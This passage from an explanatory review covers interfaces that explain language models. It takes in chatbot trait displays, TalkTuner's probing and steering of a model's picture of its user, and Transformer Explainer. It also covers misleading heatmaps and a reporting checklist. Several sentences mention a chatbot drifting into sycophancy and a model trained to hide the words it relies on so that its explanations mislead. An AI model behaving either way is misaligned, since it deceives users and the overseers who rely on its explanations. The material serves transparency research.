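The study randomly assigned 246 people to an ordinary chat, a chat with a fixed display, or a chat with a display that updated after every message. They predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, talked to it, and then judged how it had behaved. Both displays improved the predictions and judgments by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced overconfidence. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a display did better than about 64% of people without one. The updating display did better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations.

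The effects are moderate, but they come from a much larger and better controlled study than the one with medical experts. The scores need more testing. They tracked trait levels from 1 to 10 closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.90), but those levels came from instructions telling the model how strongly to show the trait. It is harder to score a chatbot that slowly becomes sycophantic over a long conversation. A test of such a display should also take its correct answers from the chatbot's messages, because anyone can match the displayed scores by reading them off.

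An earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), had less encouraging results. Participants designed chatbots for emotional support, and some saw a similar display. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, as measured by the model's internal scores, so there was room for the display to help. It increased trust in the chatbot but didn't change how people revised its instructions, so it's not clear that the added trust was an improvement.

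### Showing a chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may also adjust its answers to attributes it infers about the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which displays LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To read an attribute, the software adds a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applies a linear probe to the hidden state at the phrase's last token. Users can override a reading, and the software then shifts the hidden states in ten layers along a direction for the chosen attribute and generates a new answer.

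The probes were 94–98% accurate on conversations written by language models. With 19 human participants, their readings of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Most participants were students or researchers, so the figures may not hold for other people.

A dashboard that shows how a chatbot represents its user can be accurate about the model even when the model is wrong about the user. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. The display explained the bad advice because it matched what the model had represented. Changing the display to show his real gender, without changing the hidden states, would have made it less faithful to the model.

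The controls let participants test the display. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, a ten-day trip to the Maldives shrank to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Changing the settings gives stronger evidence than the readings alone.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were correct, and discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. But a chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still give bad advice. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. An application that displays such guesses should therefore explain how it uses them and let people correct them.

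### Teaching people how a transformer works

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs GPT-2 in a web browser. Learners enter their own text, follow it through the network and open each step to see the calculation. They can also change the settings that determine how the model picks the next token.

In the main study, 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI spent up to 45 minutes with the tool, a blog post or a series of videos. They then took a seven-question quiz without access to the material. The tool's users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. They did relatively poorly on questions about the feed-forward part, the only topic for which the tool had no interactive elements of its own.

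People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored lower on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can give people an illusion of understanding. This is a good reason to test how well users understand any explanation instead of asking whether they understood it.

The quiz came straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much people remembered later. It also didn't test whether the lesson helped them judge explanations or predict a model's behavior. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, some because they had hardly used the material. The result therefore applies to motivated learners, and the comparison could be biased if one group lost more people than the others.

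### How a display can mislead

Even correct scores can mislead people once software turns them into colours. Many programs rescale the scores of each text so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$c_i=\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

If each text's word scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, scores of 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The two heatmaps look identical, although the scores in the first text are almost equal. The highest-scoring word in every text also gets the darkest colour, even if no word mattered much. Using the same scale for all texts, with numbers beside the colours, avoids both problems.

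Colouring words by the absolute value of their scores also hides whether each word counted for or against the answer. If "good" has a score of −0.6 for a negative rating and "dull" has +0.6, the two words look equally responsible for that rating. Using one colour for positive scores and another for negative scores solves this. Raw attention weights have no signs, so the caption should explain that a marked word may have counted against the answer.

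Colouring single words is a poor way to show a joint effect, such as the combined meaning of "not bad". Underlining both words and printing the phrase's score, and perhaps their interaction, would be clearer. A reader who sees only a few marked pairs may assume that no others matter, so the caption should list the pairs the method tested.

A plausible heatmap can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Karny and colleagues (2026) cite research in which even unfaithful explanations increased trust in AI, and evidence that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the output, not on the quality of the reasoning. A model trained to hide the words it uses, like the biography classifiers, could therefore mislead users.

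Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm a heatmap does. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right. Without a heatmap, users accept 70 of the right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. With it, they accept 78 right answers but reject only 2 wrong ones, which is again 80 correct decisions. Their overall accuracy hasn't changed, but they now accept 18 wrong answers instead of 10. If accepting wrong answers is especially harmful, as in medicine, the heatmap has made things worse.

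### What to state beside the picture

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature scores. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the question (items 1 to 3), the method (4 to 7) and the evidence (8 to 10). The table applies it to gradient-weighted attention in a BERT film-review classifier, with invented results:

| Item | Filled-in example |
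| --- | --- |
| 1. Model and output | BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews; score for "negative" before the softmax, for one review |
| 2. Units and display | Words, adding the scores of word pieces; no negative scores; colours run from 0 to 0.5 for every review |
| 3. Baseline | None for the scores; the removal test uses neutral replacement words |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | The method removes nothing; in the test, a neutral word takes the original word's place |
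| 5. Path or sampling | No path or sampling; attention × gradient, averaged over 12 heads and multiplied through 12 layers |
| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores need not add up to the output; networks with identical behaviour may get different scores |
| 7. Approximation | One backward pass; no random sampling |
| 8. Sanity check | Rank correlation of 0.08 with scores from a network with random weights, over 200 reviews |
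| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Replacing the top 10% of words lowers the probability by 0.24 on average, against 0.06 for random words; changing one low-scored word barely alters the ranking (correlation 0.93) |
| 10. Known failures | Misses words that count against the rating and words that matter only together |

The checklist has no separate item for layers and heads, so anyone describing an internal method needs to include them under item 5. The stability test in item 9 matters because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, small changes to an input can greatly alter some heatmaps while barely changing the prediction.

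Few users will read ten items, so the full list belongs behind a link. The text beside the picture can be much shorter:

> The model rated this review negative, with 87% probability. Darker words had more influence on this rating, according to an approximate method. The colours don't show words that counted against the rating, or words that matter only in combination. In tests on 200 reviews, replacing the darkest words lowered the probability by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for random words.

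The probability comes first because the medical experts found it more helpful than the marked words. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that ratings with a probability of 87% are correct about 87% of the time.

A small trial can test whether people understand the caption. Half the participants see the review with the heatmap and caption, and half see only the review and its rating. Both groups predict how the rating will change after several edits, including replacing a dark word, replacing a pale one and adding "not". Comparing their predictions with the model's ratings of the edited reviews shows which group predicts better, and asking participants how confident they are shows whether the heatmap has made them overconfident.
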